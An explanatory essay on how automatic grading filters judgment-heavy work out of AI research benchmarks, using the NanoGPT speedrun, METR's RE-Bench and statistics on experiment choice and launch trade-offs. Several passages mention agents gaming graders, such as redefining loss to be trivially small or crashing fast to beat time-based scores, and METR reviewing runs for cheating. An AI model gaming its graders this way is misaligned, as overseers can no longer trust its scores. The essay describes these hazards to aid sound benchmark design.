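# How the need for automatic grading keeps judgment-heavy work out of AI research benchmarks

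## Automatic grading and the research work it checks

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. For most of the field's history, people drove every step of it. AI companies now hand part of the work to systems they have already built. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it is delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI. To know how far this can go, we need to measure how well AI systems do research, which is usually done with a benchmark.

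A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring performance on them, used to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines an automated benchmark as one in which people choose the tasks, data and metrics beforehand and the test then runs without human intervention. People therefore use their judgment only in designing the benchmark, not in scoring each result.

AI R&D benchmarks usually test agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, running code and using tools. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents do this with little or no human oversight.

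### How a program scores an agent

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) defines the terms engineers use for such tests. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt is a trial, and testers run several because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. A harness, the software around the model, passes it information and carries out its tool calls. A grader then scores either the record of the agent's steps or the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the trial ends. If the task is to book a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, regardless of what the agent says in its last message.

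One small job in real AI R&D is to make a training script run faster without making the resulting model worse. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) builds a test around a public contest of this kind, the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants must train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed body of web text, using one machine with eight graphics processors, and their score is the time it takes. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Between June 2024 and the summer of 2025, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to just under three.

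Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, turned the same contest into a task for an agent. The agent reads an existing script and its result, then proposes one change, which a second AI model writes into the code. The grader launches the script, times it from start to exit, and reads off the loss on 10,485,760 tokens (fragments of words) of held-out text. It stops any run at 1,500 seconds. For one of the two training methods that Tian and Yang compared, a script that finishes in *t* seconds with a loss *L* at or below the target earns

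$$\text{score} = -t + 20{,}000 \times \min(3.28 - L,\; 0.03)$$

Each thousandth of loss below the target is therefore worth 20 seconds, up to a cap. A script that takes 900 seconds and reaches a loss of 3.275 scores −800, which beats a script that takes 850 seconds and only just reaches the target of 3.28. A script that ends a thousandth above the target scores −1,520 however fast it runs, and a script that crashes scores −3,000.

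No person has to look at the script, because people made earlier decisions that let a program check it. At least two of those decisions are debatable. Tian and Yang set the rate of 20 seconds per thousandth before the first run, which was a judgment about how to trade speed against quality. (They tell the agent in the prompt that trading one for the other is not progress, although a sufficiently good trade would improve the score.) Jin and colleagues replace whatever loss function the agent writes with their own, since an agent could otherwise win by redefining loss as something trivially small. They accept that this also excludes honest ideas about how to calculate loss. This exclusion is a small example of the gradability filter, the selection that occurs when only work that a program can grade gets into a benchmark.

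The score also leaves out how the agent reached its solution. A similar task in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is to cut the running time of a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further, without changing its behaviour. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model's attempt at such a task. The agent reached a valid solution by trial and error. It made the script process more examples at once, failed the check that the final model was numerically almost unchanged, undid part of the change and tried again. Krishna and colleagues remark that a better grasp of how training works would have made the search more efficient. A grader that checks only the finished script would give it the same score whether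 the agent had used that understanding or trial and error.

### Why designers want a program to do the grading

The first reason to grade automatically is cost. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at the research group Epoch AI, said on its podcast that human grading would once have been "ludicrous", because benchmarks had something like a thousand questions and human time was too expensive. Anthropic's guidance for developers recommends many automatically graded questions over a few hand-graded ones, even at some loss of quality. Automatic grading is also repeatable, so testers can run next year's model through the same check and compare its score with this year's. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize relying on such tests alone, but they grant that automatic verification is objective, repeatable and cheap to scale.

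Anthropic advises that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a task, and that a task that fails this test should be rewritten. This is hard to fault as engineering advice, because ambiguous tasks add noise to the score. Applied to research, though, it removes the decisions on which two competent scientists would disagree.

The last reason has become more important as AI companies have come to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Tian and Yang used their grader to supply these scores for batches of 64 proposals at a time, which no panel of experts could keep up with. Training this way also requires a grader that doesn't give bad attempts high scores. In a related set of tasks, Tian and Yang lowered the model's score according to how much time its scripts used. A script that failed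 on its first line would have outscored every honest attempt, since it used almost no time, so they had to score every failure as if it had used the full time limit.

Jason Wei (2025) argues more generally in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. He asserts, without giving a count, that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four. He adds that a benchmark that didn't meet them would struggle to become popular.

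For open-ended work, designers commonly write a rubric instead, which is a list of criteria for the finished product, and have a person or a language model mark the work against it. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge. The LLM judge in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) gave total marks within 10 per cent of those that people gave. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites known biases in such judges and a frequent failure to match the detail of expert judgment. An LLM judge still uses judgment but doesn't need a person to do the marking, so it belongs somewhere between expert grading, in which people skilled in the subject assess the work, and fully automatic grading, in which the result comes from a fixed check such as a set of unit tests or a measured score. Even the speedrun needed some LLM judging, as Tian and Yang had a language model vote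 three times on whether each change broke the rules.

### One project from question to launch

Researchers do a wider range of work than the speedrun covers. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and sorted their work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying others' work.

Suppose a team at an AI company wants its next language model to cost less to train. The team must first decide what to try to improve, such as the training text, the model's internal design, or the optimizer, which is the rule that adjusts the model during training. No program can grade that choice when the team makes it. Its worth becomes clear only months later, and only in part, because the team never learns what the ideas it passed over would have brought. If the team picks the optimizer, it then plans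 a trial, deciding how small a model it can use, what to use as a comparison, and how many repeat runs to pay for. Owen's interviewees disagreed about how formulaic this detailed planning is.

A program is well suited to checking the long stretch of work that follows. It can test whether the code runs, check the new optimizer for bugs by comparing its numbers with those from a slow reference version, detect a stalled run, and time a finished one. The speedrun tests this part of the project, which takes up a good deal of researchers' time.

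When the trial ends, the new optimizer has reached the target loss 4 per cent sooner than the old one, and the grader has measured the time correctly. The improvement still might not be real. It could come from a lucky random start or from less careful tuning of the old optimizer, or test text might have leaked into the training data. A program can check for any of these problems once somebody has thought of it, but it takes judgment to decide whether the list of checks is long enough and whether a gain in a small model will survive in a much larger one. Jin and colleagues note that speedrun discoveries often carry over to language models in general, but the team must still judge whether this one will.

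Now it has to choose the next experiment: repeat the trial, scale it up, combine it with another idea, or drop it. Owen places this kind of high-level planning among the parts of the job that are harder to automate, along with the analysis of results, and describes it as taking relatively little time while being crucial to a project's productivity. (His interviews date from 2024, so their forecasts are a record of what researchers then expected.)

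Eventually the company uses the optimizer to train a full-sized model and has to decide whether to launch it. The new model writes better code than its predecessor and costs less to run, but it does slightly worse on long documents and answers dangerous questions a little more often. The company can measure each of these differences, but it has no agreed rate, like the 20 seconds per thousandth of loss, for deciding how large a gain in one measure makes up for a decline in another.

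Amazon's release of Nova 2.0 Lite is a real but fairly mild example. Amazon combined automated benchmarks with red-teaming, in which experts try to get the model to behave harmfully, and uplift studies, which test whether the model helps people do dangerous things. An outside study with nearly 800 participants found that the model fell below Amazon's overall risk threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that it did improve parts of the planning of radiological attacks. Krishna and colleagues report that Amazon responded with stronger filters and extra monitoring, and judged the model safe to release. Although programs produced many of the numbers, people decided how to respond to the radiological finding.

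Judgment-heavy work includes choosing the next experiment, deciding whether a result is real and weighing a launch across many measures. When such work is handed in, no agreed test settles whether it succeeded, so someone has to judge it. A well-specified task, such as the speedrun, has a goal and a test of success that are fixed before anyone starts.

### A claim in two parts

Critics of AI R&D benchmarks make two separate claims. The first is that the need for automatic grading keeps judgment-heavy work out of the benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent cannot hill-climb (improve a measured score by small steps) its way to a good set of hypotheses or to a decision about what evidence would settle a question. The second claim is that, because this work is missing, a high score is a poor guide to an AI system's ability to do AI R&D. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists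 ambiguous objectives, longer time horizons, coordination across projects and messier feedback among the things that benchmarks do not fully capture. It concludes that scores can show AI systems getting closer to automating AI R&D, but not how far away that is.

Benchmarks could leave out judgment-heavy work without their scores being misleading. Perhaps the systems that do best on well-specified tasks are also the best at choosing experiments, so a speedrun score would be informative about both. Or perhaps engineering is so large a share of the work that automating it would transform AI R&D anyway. Six of Owen's eight interviewees leaned toward this second view, predicting that a system able to solve the engineering tests he showed them could automate AI R&D to a significant degree, while two objected that real research depends on harder and more open-ended tasks. Scores can also mislead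 for reasons unrelated to grading, such as a model having seen the test's answers in training. An inventory of benchmark tasks can therefore establish what the tests contain, but finding out whether the scores mislead requires comparing them with performance on the missing work.

Being hard to grade is different from being hard to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Epoch AI's Adamczewski describes a software test in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from its documentation and from watching it run. He guesses that one of the programs AI systems have rebuilt would take an unaided engineer several weeks, though he calls this extremely speculative. A machine can still check the copy against the original. Other tasks are easy to do but hard to grade. Wei points out that anyone can invent a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for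 people would take years. Proposing an experiment may be similar, since a model could be excellent at it and no quick test would show it.

Wei's law does give a reason to expect some connection, because if companies train their models mostly on what a program can check, the models may well end up weaker at everything else. But that is a prediction about AI systems, and the absence of a test is no evidence for it. The way people use AI at work isn't straightforward evidence either. Engineers at Anthropic told interviewers that they tend to delegate tasks whose results they can easily check and keep most tasks involving design or "taste" for themselves. They might do so because the model is bad at design, or because they would have trouble telling whether it was. Separating these explanations requires scoring the judgment itself, if only through a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in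 for the quality that matters. *TasteVal* (2026) attempts this for the choice of experiments.

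## The argument that ambiguous, delayed and multi-objective work is left out

*Benchmarking real work*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls tasks fuzzier the harder they are to evaluate, whether because the goal is unsettled or because it is hard to tell if a clear goal has been met. The essay argues that long software projects contain more fuzzy work than benchmarks do, because designers leave out tasks they struggle to grade. *LABBench2* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do biology, covers only abilities that are easy to measure, and its designers acknowledge that the outcomes of real research can be impossible to verify. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* attributes the problem to the need to run tests quickly and often, which limits designers to "clean", close-ended tasks.

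The team that wants its next language model to cost less to train has to choose an idea, decide whether it worked, and eventually decide whether to launch the model. Each of these decisions is hard to grade automatically for a different reason.

### Choosing what to try

Suppose the team has five ideas and enough computing time to test one of them properly. It tests the new optimizer, which cuts the cost of training by 2 per cent. If the other four ideas would have saved nothing, the team could not have chosen better. If one of them, say a different way of selecting training text, would have saved 10 per cent, the team passed up 8 points. The measured result is 2 per cent in both cases. To grade the choice, a program would have to calculate

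$$\text{shortfall} = \max(v_1, \dots, v_5) - v_{\text{chosen}}$$

where $v_i$ is the saving from idea $i$, and the team has seen only one of the five values. It could find the others by running the other four experiments, but then it would have had no need to choose.

Even all five values wouldn't quite settle the matter, because a good bet can lose. An idea with an even chance of saving 10 per cent or nothing is a better bet than one certain to save 2 per cent, but half the time it will look worse. Telling skill from luck takes many such choices, and a team makes few large ones. The record is also incomplete when a team abandons an idea, because the team never learns what another month would have brought. Kirgis and colleagues include recognising that an approach has failed among the things an agent can't achieve by hill-climbing.

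The value of a research idea can also become clear very late. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real data. The 2014 paper did not claim that its samples were better than those of existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. It became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Machine translation took longer. Researchers had neural approaches by 1997, but older statistical methods kept winning the benchmarks until computing power, data and training techniques had improved enough, around 2014. A program that compared translations in 1997 would have given the neural approach a failing grade, which would have been correct for anyone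 who needed a translator that year.

Lotfi and colleagues picked these famous successes with hindsight. Many other ideas presumably did badly at first and kept doing badly, so the examples show that an early grade can be wrong, but not how often. They do explain why the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats setting a research direction as the standard case of a task nobody can verify, unlike running an experiment, where the code either works or doesn't.

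### Deciding whether a gain is real

Suppose now that the team trains three models with the old optimizer and three with the new one, and the new ones score 0.6 points higher on average on some test. Repeat runs of the same method differ from each other with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{3} + \frac{0.5^2}{3}} \approx 0.41$$

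The gain is therefore about one and a half standard errors. With so few runs, the usual statistical test (a two-sided t-test at the 5 per cent level) requires about 2.8 standard errors, or a gain of 1.13 points. If the two optimizers were equally good, about 22 per cent of such trials would still show a gap of at least 0.6 points. But the trial is also compatible with a true gain of 1.5 points, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that the optimizer does nothing.

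If the gap and the spread stayed the same, seven runs on each side would be enough to pass the test. A program can calculate that, but it can't work out from the result what the team should do. The extra runs would be cheap for a small model, but for a large one they might cost more than the optimizer would ever save. A sensible team might then adopt the optimizer on weak evidence or drop it without knowing whether it works.

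The problem gets worse when the team tries many things. If it tests 20 useless variants and accepts any that passes at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive, assuming the tests are independent, is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The variant that passes will look like a discovery, even if it passed by chance. A standard correction is to divide the threshold by the number of attempts. With 20 variants, a 5 per cent threshold becomes 0.25 per cent for each, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5 per cent but also means missing more real improvements. A program can apply this correction if it is given the number of attempts. But if the team also tried eight variants in short runs the week before, stopped two early because they looked bad, and changed the test text once, someone has to decide how many attempts to count.

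### Weighing one model against another

At launch the measurements may be perfectly sound and still not settle anything. Say model A scores 80 on coding and 70 on honesty, while model B scores 76 and 78. If the company gives coding a weight of $w$ and honesty the remaining $1-w$, the totals are

$$A = 80w + 70(1-w) = 70 + 10w, \qquad B = 76w + 78(1-w) = 78 - 2w$$

and A wins only when $w$ is greater than two thirds. With equal weights B wins by 77 to 75. If coding counts for 80 per cent, A wins by 78 to 76.4. Setting the weight above two thirds means that the company values one point of coding at more than two points of honesty. No program that measures the models can supply that number.

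The weight also has no meaning apart from the tests. If somebody doubles the length of the honesty test by adding easy questions that both models answer correctly, the honesty scores become 85 and 89, and A now wins whenever coding's weight is above one half, though neither model has changed. A company could avoid weights by setting a minimum, such as 75 on the original honesty test, which rules out A, but the company would still have to choose that minimum. A program could pick the winner without help if one model led on every measure, but that gets less likely as measures are added, and real launches involve far more than two.

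Lotfi and colleagues argue that whether a machine can do a task is a matter of fact, while whether it is safe or aligned depends on criteria that people have to work out by deliberation. This distinction is probably too sharp for honesty, parts of which are easy to check, such as whether a source that a model cites exists. But it fits well the question of how much weight to give each objective. More money or time would help graders assess a choice of experiment or a claimed gain, because there is some fact about what the experiments would have shown, but it would not determine the right weight.

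### From missing work to a misleading score

A little algebra shows when the missing work makes a score misleading, and by how much. Let $g$ be the share of AI R&D tasks that a program can grade, $p_g$ the AI system's success rate on those tasks, and $p_u$ its success rate on the rest. A benchmark that fairly samples the gradable tasks reports $p_g$. The success rate across all the work is $g\,p_g + (1-g)\,p_u$, so the benchmark overstates success by

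$$p_g - \big[g\,p_g + (1-g)\,p_u\big] = (1-g)(p_g - p_u)$$

With $g = 0.4$, $p_g = 0.9$ and $p_u = 0.3$, the benchmark reports 90 per cent when the true rate is 54 per cent. These numbers are illustrative and estimate nothing. Changing them shows how much depends on each:

| Gradable share | Success on gradable tasks | Success on the rest | True rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
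| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |

In the last row, the benchmark omits most of the work, but its score is still exactly right because the system does equally well on the included and omitted work. If it did better on the omitted work, the benchmark would understate the system's ability. So critics need evidence both that the omitted share is large and that AI systems are worse at it.

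The same condition applies to time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, the companion essay to *Benchmarking real work*, points out that if models succeeded equally often at clean and fuzzy two-hour tasks, it wouldn't matter which kind a designer picked. According to the essay, fuzziness plausibly makes a task harder than its length suggests, in which case published time horizons are too long. The essay doesn't measure the size of this effect.

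Trends in the score can also mislead. If a new model raises $p_g$ from 0.9 to 1 and leaves $p_u$ at 0.3, the benchmark score rises by 10 points and the true rate by 4. If the next model doubles $p_u$ to 0.6, the true rate rises from 58 to 76 per cent, but the score stays at its maximum. A forecaster who relied on the score would overrate the first improvement and miss the second, larger one. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* warns forecasters against extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure, which it calls "streetlighting".

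Speed is a separate matter, since AI could make research much faster without being able to do all of it. Let $g$ now stand for the gradable share of researchers' working time, which may differ from its share of tasks. If AI makes that part $s$ times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-g) + g/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a machine. If $g = 0.4$ and $s = 10$, the speed-up is $1/0.64$, or about 1.56. Even if the gradable work took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 1.67.

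This calculation assumes that the team still needs as much of the slow work as before, which may be wrong. The economist Benjamin Jones, who models how AI speeds up research, identifies three deciding factors: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of such bottlenecks. A team that can test all five of its ideas no longer has to choose well among them. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay on software engineering from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes often making up for an AI system's poor choices by having it do a project far more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work. The essay also argues that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre research taste could speed up progress a great deal. Replacing judgment with extra work is less effective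 when each experiment ties up expensive hardware, because labour is then no longer the main cost.

### Why models may be worse at what a program cannot check

The main theoretical reason to expect $p_u$ to be lower than $p_g$ is Wei's "verifier's law", which holds that ease of training is "proportional" to ease of verification. He goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He reasons that an automatic check can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, and that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps with a clear signal at each. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that when nobody can verify a task, improvement has to come from skills that generalise from other training, or from weaker methods such as imitation.

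If Wei is right, the same property that gets a task into a benchmark also makes it good training material, so a benchmark would tend to contain the work on which companies have found it easiest to improve their models. But "proportional" is a figure of speech, as Wei measures neither how verifiable tasks are nor how easily AI can be trained to solve them. He supports the law by observing that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. Since he also thinks that virtually all popular benchmarks are easy to verify, he has few hard-to-verify ones to compare them with.

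Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress and found that three had sped up. The trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was two to three times as steep as for other models. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML, a machine-learning test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. But WeirdML is also graded automatically, so ease of grading can't explain the difference by itself.

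Redwood Research argues that easy checking helps a model both during training and while it works. An agent that can write its own tests can keep changing its solution until they pass, so it can recover from most of its mistakes. Redwood divides tasks into those an agent can readily check for itself, those only its trainers can readily check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. It judges that performance falls much more between the first and second groups than between the second and third. On this view, a score overstates ability most when the agent can test its work against something close to the real grader, as in the speedrun, and less when the grader is hidden and the agent has no good way to approximate it.

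The estimates behind this argument come mostly from one researcher's trials and partly from other people's results, using models that companies have since replaced. In spring 2026 the essay put the 50 per cent time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas at around 20 times the figure for the task suite of METR, the testing organisation. The author had expected about four times. For tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the essay puts the horizon at a half to a third of the figure for METR's suite. It also says that little current AI R&D is easy to check, since most experiments are expensive to evaluate or need judgment to design and interpret.

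Some of the gap may come from how easily tasks can be split up rather than how easily they can be checked. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested that models do well on these tasks partly because the tasks are easy to divide and delegate. Rebuilding a large program, for instance, may amount to a long series of small jobs. If ease of division is the main reason models do well, they should also do well on hard-to-grade work that splits up easily, and $p_u$ could be higher than Wei's law implies.

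### Objections to the argument

One objection is that an expert can assess nearly anything given enough time, so the share of work that can be graded would grow with the budget. *Benchmarking real work* suggests that all the grading over a task's lifetime should take about as much effort as having a person do the task once. If each grade takes 5 per cent of that effort, a task that takes an engineer 40 hours could be graded 20 times at two hours each. The essay proposes collecting tasks from engineers' ordinary work, because someone who has just finished a job can quickly tell whether an agent's version would have served as well. Wei similarly argues that work done in advance can make checking much easier. Reading code to see if it is correct is tedious, but once somebody has written good test cases, a program can check any number of solutions.

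This objection holds for much of the missing work. A reader of *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks*, another LessWrong essay, suggests separating tasks that are merely expensive to verify from those that are hard to verify in other ways, and expects AI to take over the expensive ones much sooner. Testing all five of the team's ideas is expensive in this sense. But *Benchmarking real work* concedes that its scheme would probably still miss the fuzziest tasks, such as writing strategy documents and doing exploratory research. In the launch example, paying more experts would show how widely people disagree about the weight, but it would not make any one of their answers correct.

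A second objection is that delayed outcomes can still be used in a test if it draws on old decisions whose results are now known. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected 1,585 pairs of competing ideas from papers that reported results for both, and asked which idea had won on more benchmarks. This avoids the problem of experiments nobody ran, because researchers had tested both ideas. On 45 pairs about language processing, the majority vote of five experts was right 22 times, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 other pairs, with help from a paper-search tool, was right 29 times. Without such training, leading models of the time did no better than chance. Seven pairs is a small margin, but the experiment shows that a program can grade one kind of research judgment. *Teaching Language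 Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

To get clean answers, though, Wen and colleagues dropped pairs that ended in a tie, pairs with results on fewer than three benchmarks, and papers that aimed to understand or rethink something. Each exclusion makes sense, but together they remove many of the cases a researcher would find hard to decide. The test also defines the winning idea as the one with better benchmark results, so neural translation would have counted as the wrong choice for years.

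*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scores research ideas by what other researchers later did. Jiang had a language model generate 200 ideas from a 2023 standpoint and compared them with 27,589 papers from the next 30 months. Each idea earns the score of the most successful paper that closely resembles it, weighted 60 per cent on citations and 40 per cent on publication at a leading conference. Ideas from a system that first searched the literature averaged 0.297, against 0.119 for ideas from the same model without the search. An LLM judge rated the two sets almost identically, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, so the later record contained information that the immediate grade lacked. But an idea that resembles no later paper scores zero, and Jiang admits that this may only mean nobody pursued it, and that the method favours ideas close to what the field was going to do anyway.

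*TasteVal* runs the experiments a model chooses, on tasks designed to give quick feedback, so it does not rely on old records. Hindsight is least useful for launch decisions. After releasing model A, a company can see A's effects but not what model B would have done, and it still has to decide how to weigh A's effects to judge whether they were good overall.

Longer tasks might also test judgment indirectly. *Benchmarking real work* notes that an agent with an ambitious research goal and a clear final measure has to set priorities and ration its resources, even if nobody grades those decisions. Redwood Research's trials included a task like this, in which an AI system tried to improve something that people had already optimised heavily. It made as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and a little over a week. Its progress was limited mostly by its ability to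 find good ideas and decide which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. So an automatically graded task can expose poor judgment. But such tests can be very expensive, their single final score mixes judgment with engineering skill, and judgment counts only if it improves that score.

The remaining objection is that training a model on checkable work may also improve it at everything else, so that $p_u$ rises along with $p_g$. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this for ordinary conversation, which has no answer key, in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a small language model with the same method and the same number of prompts. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with a program checking its answers. Another was trained on open-ended chat, with its replies scored by a reward model, a second AI model trained on human preferences. They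 then measured how often an LLM judge preferred each copy's replies to those of a reference model. On one chat benchmark, mathematics training raised this rate from 4 to 30 per cent, and chat training raised it to 61 per cent. On another, mathematics training raised it from 26.5 to 64 per cent, and chat training raised it to 79 per cent. Mathematics training therefore produced about 45 per cent of the gain from chat training on the first benchmark and 71 per cent on the second. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, did about as well at chat as the copy trained on mathematics, so more checkable training didn't close the gap.

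The models had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and writing a pleasing reply is very different from choosing an experiment. The chat-trained copy may also have had an advantage, because it was trained on a reward similar to the final test. Still, the result fits a middle position, in which training on checkable work raises $p_u$, but more slowly than $p_g$.

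The copy trained on chat never saw a reference answer, yet it scored 79.2 per cent on a standard mathematics test, against 79.8 for the copy trained on mathematics. This also weakens the case for expecting a permanent gap, because it means companies can train models on work that no fixed program can check, provided they have a reward model that tracks quality well enough. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) attempts this for research ideas. It trains a judge to predict which of two papers will collect more citations, then uses the judge's scores to train a model that proposes ideas. The quality of the resulting judgment depends on how well citations reflect the value of an idea. Like the record that Jiang used, citations are slow to arrive and give no information about work that nobody has tried.

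## What benchmark designs and surveys show about which work is tested

Benchmark designers publish the rules their tasks must meet, so it is fairly easy to check whether the gradability filter exists. METR's task suite is a good place to start because forecasters rely heavily on the time horizons it produces and METR has written frankly about the suite's limits.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes METR's original suite of 170 tasks, all scored by a program. HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, supplied 97 of them. Another 66 were single-step questions that take a person a few seconds, and the remaining seven made up RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that people worked on for eight hours each. An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a scoring function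 that returns a number from 0 to 1, so work for which nobody can write a scoring function cannot become an HCAST task. METR has since enlarged the suite, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still describes the tasks as well-specified, with "clear success criteria that can be automatically evaluated".

Ease of grading was only part of METR's reason for choosing software tasks. David Rein, a METR researcher, told Filan (2026), in episode *47* of the podcast AXRP, that METR worries most about what AI could do in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI R&D, and that AI companies concentrate on the same areas. He also said that a benchmark is much easier to run when a program can verify the output, and that it is very hard to write an automatic check for creative fiction.

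### What the scoring functions measure

RE-Bench is the part of the suite closest to AI R&D. Each of its seven tasks has one number to improve:

| Task | What the agent has to do | What the program measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script faster without changing its behaviour | Logarithm of the running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast graphics-processor code for a running-total calculation | Logarithm of the running time |
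| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose internal word table somebody has scrambled | log(loss − 1.5) on test text |
| Restricted Architecture | Build a text-prediction model without certain standard operations, such as division | log(loss − 1.5) on test text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one | Loss with those settings, plus the error in the predicted loss |
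| Finetune GPT-2 | Turn a small, old language model into a good chatbot | Share of comparisons it wins, with another language model as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust | Get an older model to solve programming-contest problems | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

These functions contain decisions about value that METR made in advance. In the two tasks scored by log(loss − 1.5), for example, cutting the loss from 3.5 to 2.5 earns exactly as much as cutting it from 2.5 to 2.0:

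$$\log\frac{3.5-1.5}{2.5-1.5} \;=\; \log\frac{2.5-1.5}{2.0-1.5} \;=\; \log 2$$

A team building a real model might value those two improvements very differently, depending on what the model was for. METR also had to choose a pass mark, because calculating a time horizon requires turning each score into a pass or a fail. For RE-Bench, it chose the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

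The tasks do leave some room for judgment along the way. In the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent has to choose settings for a model trained with 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, using only runs of less than 10¹⁶, under a fiftieth of that size. It must decide which small runs are worth doing and how far to trust them. The team wondering whether its new optimizer will still help in a much larger model faces a similar problem. A program can grade the agent's answer because the larger model is still small enough for METR to find out how well the chosen settings work. A company may be able to afford only one run at the size of its next flagship model.

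Two benchmarks from 2026 follow the same pattern. In PostTrainBench, as Kirgis and colleagues describe it, agents further train small language models within a fixed time, and the resulting models are scored on question-answering tests. Agents can choose their training method but not what counts as a better model. In MLS-Bench, agents try to improve machine-learning methods, which is closer to research, and a program compares their results with those of human experts. But agents may change only a narrow part of the code, so someone else has already decided where the improvement should come from.

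### The limits METR admits

In its paper, METR lists five ways its original suite differs from real work, starting with automatic scoring. METR acknowledges that the format this imposes on solutions tends to reduce open-endedness and "the need for sensible value judgments". The other differences are that agents don't have to deal with other agents, seldom have to ration a scarce resource, rarely face serious consequences for a single mistake, and work in environments that change little unless the agents act.

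To find out how much such differences matter, METR rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. They improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, which is some evidence that forecasts based on the trend aren't badly wrong. But a program scored every task, so the comparison doesn't measure how models do on work that no program can score.

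Witkin, one of METR's harshest critics, agrees that its task suite leaves out open-ended work. *Against the METR graph* quotes the list of five differences and points out that no model in the original study passed more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. He disagrees with METR about how useful time horizons are, but most of his other objections concern how METR timed the people who did the tasks rather than grading.

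METR (2026), a note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, also raises the concern behind Wei's law, that companies can train their models on anything a program can grade. According to the note, building gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at all is hard because METR would essentially have to make more realistic training tasks than the companies do. It adds that METR, like most designers, mainly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which could introduce a different bias.

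METR still has several people review runs in which an agent may have cheated and correct the scores. It flags these runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. The reviewers' job, though, is to decide whether the agent earned its score honestly. METR separately tried grading finished work as a whole, and success rates dropped substantially.

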